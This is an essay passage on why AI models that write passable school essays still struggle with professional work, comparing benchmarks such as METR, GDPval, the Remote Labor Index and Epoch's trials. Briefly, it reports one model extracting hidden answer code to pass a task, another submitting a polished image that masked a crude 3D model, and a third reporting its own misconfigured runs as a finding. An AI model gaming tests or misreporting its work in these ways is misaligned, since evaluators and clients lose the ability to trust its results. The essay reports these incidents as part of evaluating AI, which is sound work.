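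The Metaculus forecast for the harder of the two questions about general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasts on the site had also moved closer in 2022, but their earlier reversal after GPT-3 is a reason not to read much into two years of movement.

The history essay was on the list again in October 2023. Among respondents who named years, the average wait until AI had a 50% chance of writing one was about 1.2 years shorter than in 2022, a difference small enough to be random variation. The panel as a whole still put the milestone in the future, more than ten months after teachers had started finding ChatGPT's essays among their students' work.

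## Why good essays did not mean professional work could be replaced

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. A gap that long is hard to defend, but tasks and occupations do differ. An essay is a single task, while a job in law or marketing consists of many, and part of the job is finding out what they are.

### What makes an essay easy for a language model

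A school essay is short, and the question usually tells the student everything they need to know about the assignment. A student writing about the causes of the First World War doesn't need to ask the teacher what the essay is for or who else has to approve it. Pretraining data also included many good answers to such questions, which helped ChatGPT do better on familiar subjects than on obscure ones.

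Someone who hires a writer for a press release or a grant application often leaves out much of the information the writer needs. The writer has to find out what the organisation has already said publicly, check the figures, and revise the draft when the client changes their mind. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that sometimes nobody has said what needs doing. He adds that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. Graders in Abu Dhabi also agreed poorly about some essays, so this kind of disagreement can't be what kept models out of paid work.

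A more important difference is how many faults the reader tolerates. Suppose a piece of work has n parts, and a model does each part acceptably 80% of the time, independently of the others. A teacher passes the work if at least 60% of the parts are acceptable, but a client accepts it only if all of them are, which happens with probability 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of parts | Chance that the teacher passes it | Chance that the client accepts it |
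| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 94% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 11% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

Longer work is slightly safer when the teacher judges it, because good and bad parts average out. But the client needs every part to be right, and the chance of that falls quickly as the work gets longer, as it did for the 50-token answers that had to be entirely right. Real clients forgive small faults, and real workers go back and fix their mistakes. However, a mistake early in a project can spoil everything that depends on it, whereas a wrong date in the second paragraph of an essay usually leaves the third intact.

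### Professional writers and the first chatbots

Google had professional writers try Wordcraft, an experimental writing assistant, on their own stories. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), which appeared in the same month as ChatGPT, reports that the writers mostly asked Wordcraft repeatedly to continue, elaborate on or rewrite a passage, then chose the best suggestions and edited them into their text. Writers who worked this way had to give up control of the story, because the suggestions rarely followed their plans.

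The writers had the most success with Wordcraft when they used its weaknesses. One deliberately picked repetitive suggestions that didn't advance the plot and filled in the gaps later. Another got a wolf that plucked petals with human hands, and a third thought this absurd tone suited poetry. These writers had plans that the tool could spoil, as does a client who commissions a piece, while a student with an essay due usually has none. But Wordcraft was a different system from ChatGPT, so its repetitiveness is weak evidence of what OpenAI's models could do that month.

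The best-known early experiment on professional writing gave a much more favourable result. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited college-educated professionals online and gave them writing tasks that matched their occupations, with incentives to do the work well. A random half could use ChatGPT. The final version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), covers 453 participants. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

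A worker who needs 40% less time per task can do about two-thirds more tasks in a day. The gains went mainly to the weaker writers, so the gap between participants narrowed. Two weeks later, participants from the ChatGPT group were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs.

Noy said in MIT Alumni's *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks* that the time saved would be smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write prompts. For example, if a task falls from 30 minutes to 18 but then needs six minutes of checking, the saving drops from 40% to 20%. The experiment measured people working with ChatGPT, so it could not show whether employers would need fewer workers. Zhang said wages and employment depended on many things the study had not measured.

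Freelance marketplaces offer some evidence on that question, because clients there often buy a single piece of writing. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to the new tools. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs the more exposed freelancers got fell by about 2% and their earnings fell by about 5%, relative to the less exposed group. A strong record on the platform did not protect them, which makes sense if ChatGPT let weaker writers catch up, as it did in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

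Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found a larger effect on demand. Advertisements for freelance writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to those for jobs that relied more on manual skills. An advertisement doesn't always lead to a contract, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both studies are evidence that ChatGPT replaced some paid work. The work exposed to ChatGPT included pieces that closely resemble a school essay, such as a few hundred words on a common subject from a short brief.

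### Comparing tasks by how long they take

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do by the length of the tasks they can complete. It mostly uses software tasks and times skilled people doing them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

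P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If k is 1, P is 33% for a task twice as long as h and 9% for one ten times as long.

According to Lee, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about 4 minutes. METR's table of January 2026 put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. The forensic science students in Split took almost three hours to write 800 to 1,000 words. With k at 1, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would give GPT-4 a 2% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a horizon of 30 seconds would give GPT-3.5 about a 0.3% chance. Yet both models could write an essay of 800 to 1,000 words on request, and most of those essays were usable.

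METR never claimed that its curve applied to essays, and it would be a mistake to apply it to them. How long a task takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty only among tasks in which they spend their time on similar things. Much of the three hours a student spends on an essay goes on reading, remembering and putting sentences together. A language model does most of this in pretraining and the rest in seconds. A programmer may spend three hours finding out why something doesn't work, and each attempt depends on what the last one showed. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes on METR's measure is therefore consistent with its ability to write passable essays.

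Marcus made a related objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), arguing that METR's whole graph rested on a flawed premise, although he praised the care taken in building its collection of problems. One problem, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* was more sympathetic. It pointed out that no single test is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models, and that measuring tasks by how long humans take let METR join several tests together.

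Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Software can score every task, none requires dealing with other people or programs that act on their own, few involve a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong for programming, where models with longer horizons have also proved more useful, but it is a fair warning about other jobs.

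### GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised the tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. One task is to write a price quotation from a maker of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

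At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional on about half of the tasks OpenAI had published. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, gives 74% as the top score in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached that score by winning 60% of the comparisons and tying another 14%. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average.

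Models had no special advantage on plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time on plain text, and GPT-5 only 22%. Opus 4.1 won 46% of the time on PDF documents. The Decoder suggests that neat layouts impressed the judges, an advantage that disappears in plain text. The win rates may also have been low because the models had to beat an experienced professional, whereas an essay only has to pass.

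Brand and Burnham note that all the information needed for each GDPval task is in the prompt, in the attached files or on the web. The model can't ask the client questions and gets no comments on a draft. GDPval resembles an exam in this respect, and a high score doesn't show whether the model could have found out what the client wanted.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 1,853 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, 130 points above its predecessor, Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the scale works as it does in chess, the newer model should win about 68% of comparisons between the two. The rating doesn't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

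### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are invented but based on real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead collected 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for pay, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and reports. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost about $633, although half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost no more than $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Report writing was one of the few areas in which the early systems had any success.

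The gap between the top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index was greatest in February 2026, when they were 74% and 4%. Most of the index's freelance projects involve images, sound or video, which the models handled much worse than text, and the projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But like GDPval's tasks, they are unusually self-contained. The index leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge.

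Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays figures Anthropic published on 9 November of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this comparison.

Some of the rise came from test conditions that let the models use more of their ability. The first models tested had only an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale, later allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The critic replaces a small part of what a human client does, but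 it has only the brief to go by and can't add what the client forgot to include.

The evaluators also had to guard against work that only looked finished. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. The automated judge often failed to open the underlying files, much as a teacher who admired the prose of a ChatGPT essay might not check its references.

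The index also gives reason to doubt that longer tasks are always harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The center therefore decided not to report a time horizon.

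### METR's latest results

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and some that depend on judgment, to its measurements. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress that METR finds increasingly difficult to measure. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is almost 700 times GPT-4's horizon.

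Models' judgment lagged behind their writing. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is easiest to use where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a new research plan is good, so there is little to reward in the meantime.

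The estimates of long horizons are also imprecise. Lee notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Software that checks only the answer would pass this work, even though an employer would count it as a failure.

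### Where the tests disagree

Some newer tests make the model find the information it needs. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work through multi-week projects using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

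GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November, covers eleven fields. In its finance test, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the model has to find what it needs in about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored anything in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit if the tests reveal gaps.

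*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on work done by Epoch's own staff. Each model met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if it had come from an employee. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

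Hong and her colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them tends to be left with tasks AI can't do, so "every task failed" is a less general result than it sounds. But newer models have not yet changed that result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

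| Test | Date of result | What the model has to work from | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | February 2026 | Full instructions and files | An expert prefers the work or calls it a tie | 74% of tasks |
| AA-Briefcase | June 2026 | Thousands of scattered documents | It meets every criterion | 3% of tasks |
| Epoch's own work | October 2026 | Context that the model must gather | An employee could have submitted it | None, though models met 65% of requirements |
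| GDPx | November 2026 | A simulated workplace | It completes the task | 12% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | A client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept it | 41.3% of projects |
| METR | November 2026 | Mostly self-contained software tasks | It succeeds half the time | Tasks of about a work week |

Models score highest on tests that give them everything they need and lowest on tests that make them search for information. Task length doesn't explain the difference, since Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects that had taken people 29 hours on average, while Opus 5.5 completed only 12% of the GDPx tasks, which have an eight-hour limit. The scoring method also matters, because a model could meet most of the requirements on AA-Briefcase and still complete very few tasks, as in the calculation for the teacher and the client.

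METR and the Remote Labor Index disagree more deeply, because METR finds that models succeed less often as tasks get longer and the Remote Labor Index finds no such decline. Both can be right about the work they cover. Programming tasks resemble one another enough for length to matter, whereas an animation and a music transcription have little in common. Knowing that a task would take a person a week therefore helps a good deal in predicting whether a model can do it in programming, but much less in a job that mixes different kinds of task.

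Progress outside these tests seems to have been gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's output on over 6,000 text tasks from American occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps. If they are right, there may never be a single month when AI becomes able to do professional writing, as there seemed to be for essays in December 2022.

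Job cuts don't show that a model can do the work, because a company can cut staff before a model is able to replace them. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026. A company may also blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are poor.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses hiring and share price data rather than companies' explanations. It compares 34.8 million American job advertisements with each firm's exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves. It infers exposure from how the firm's share price moves with the use of such agents. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The lower growth was concentrated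 in junior posts and was not statistically significant for senior ones. After accounting for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general made no detectable difference.
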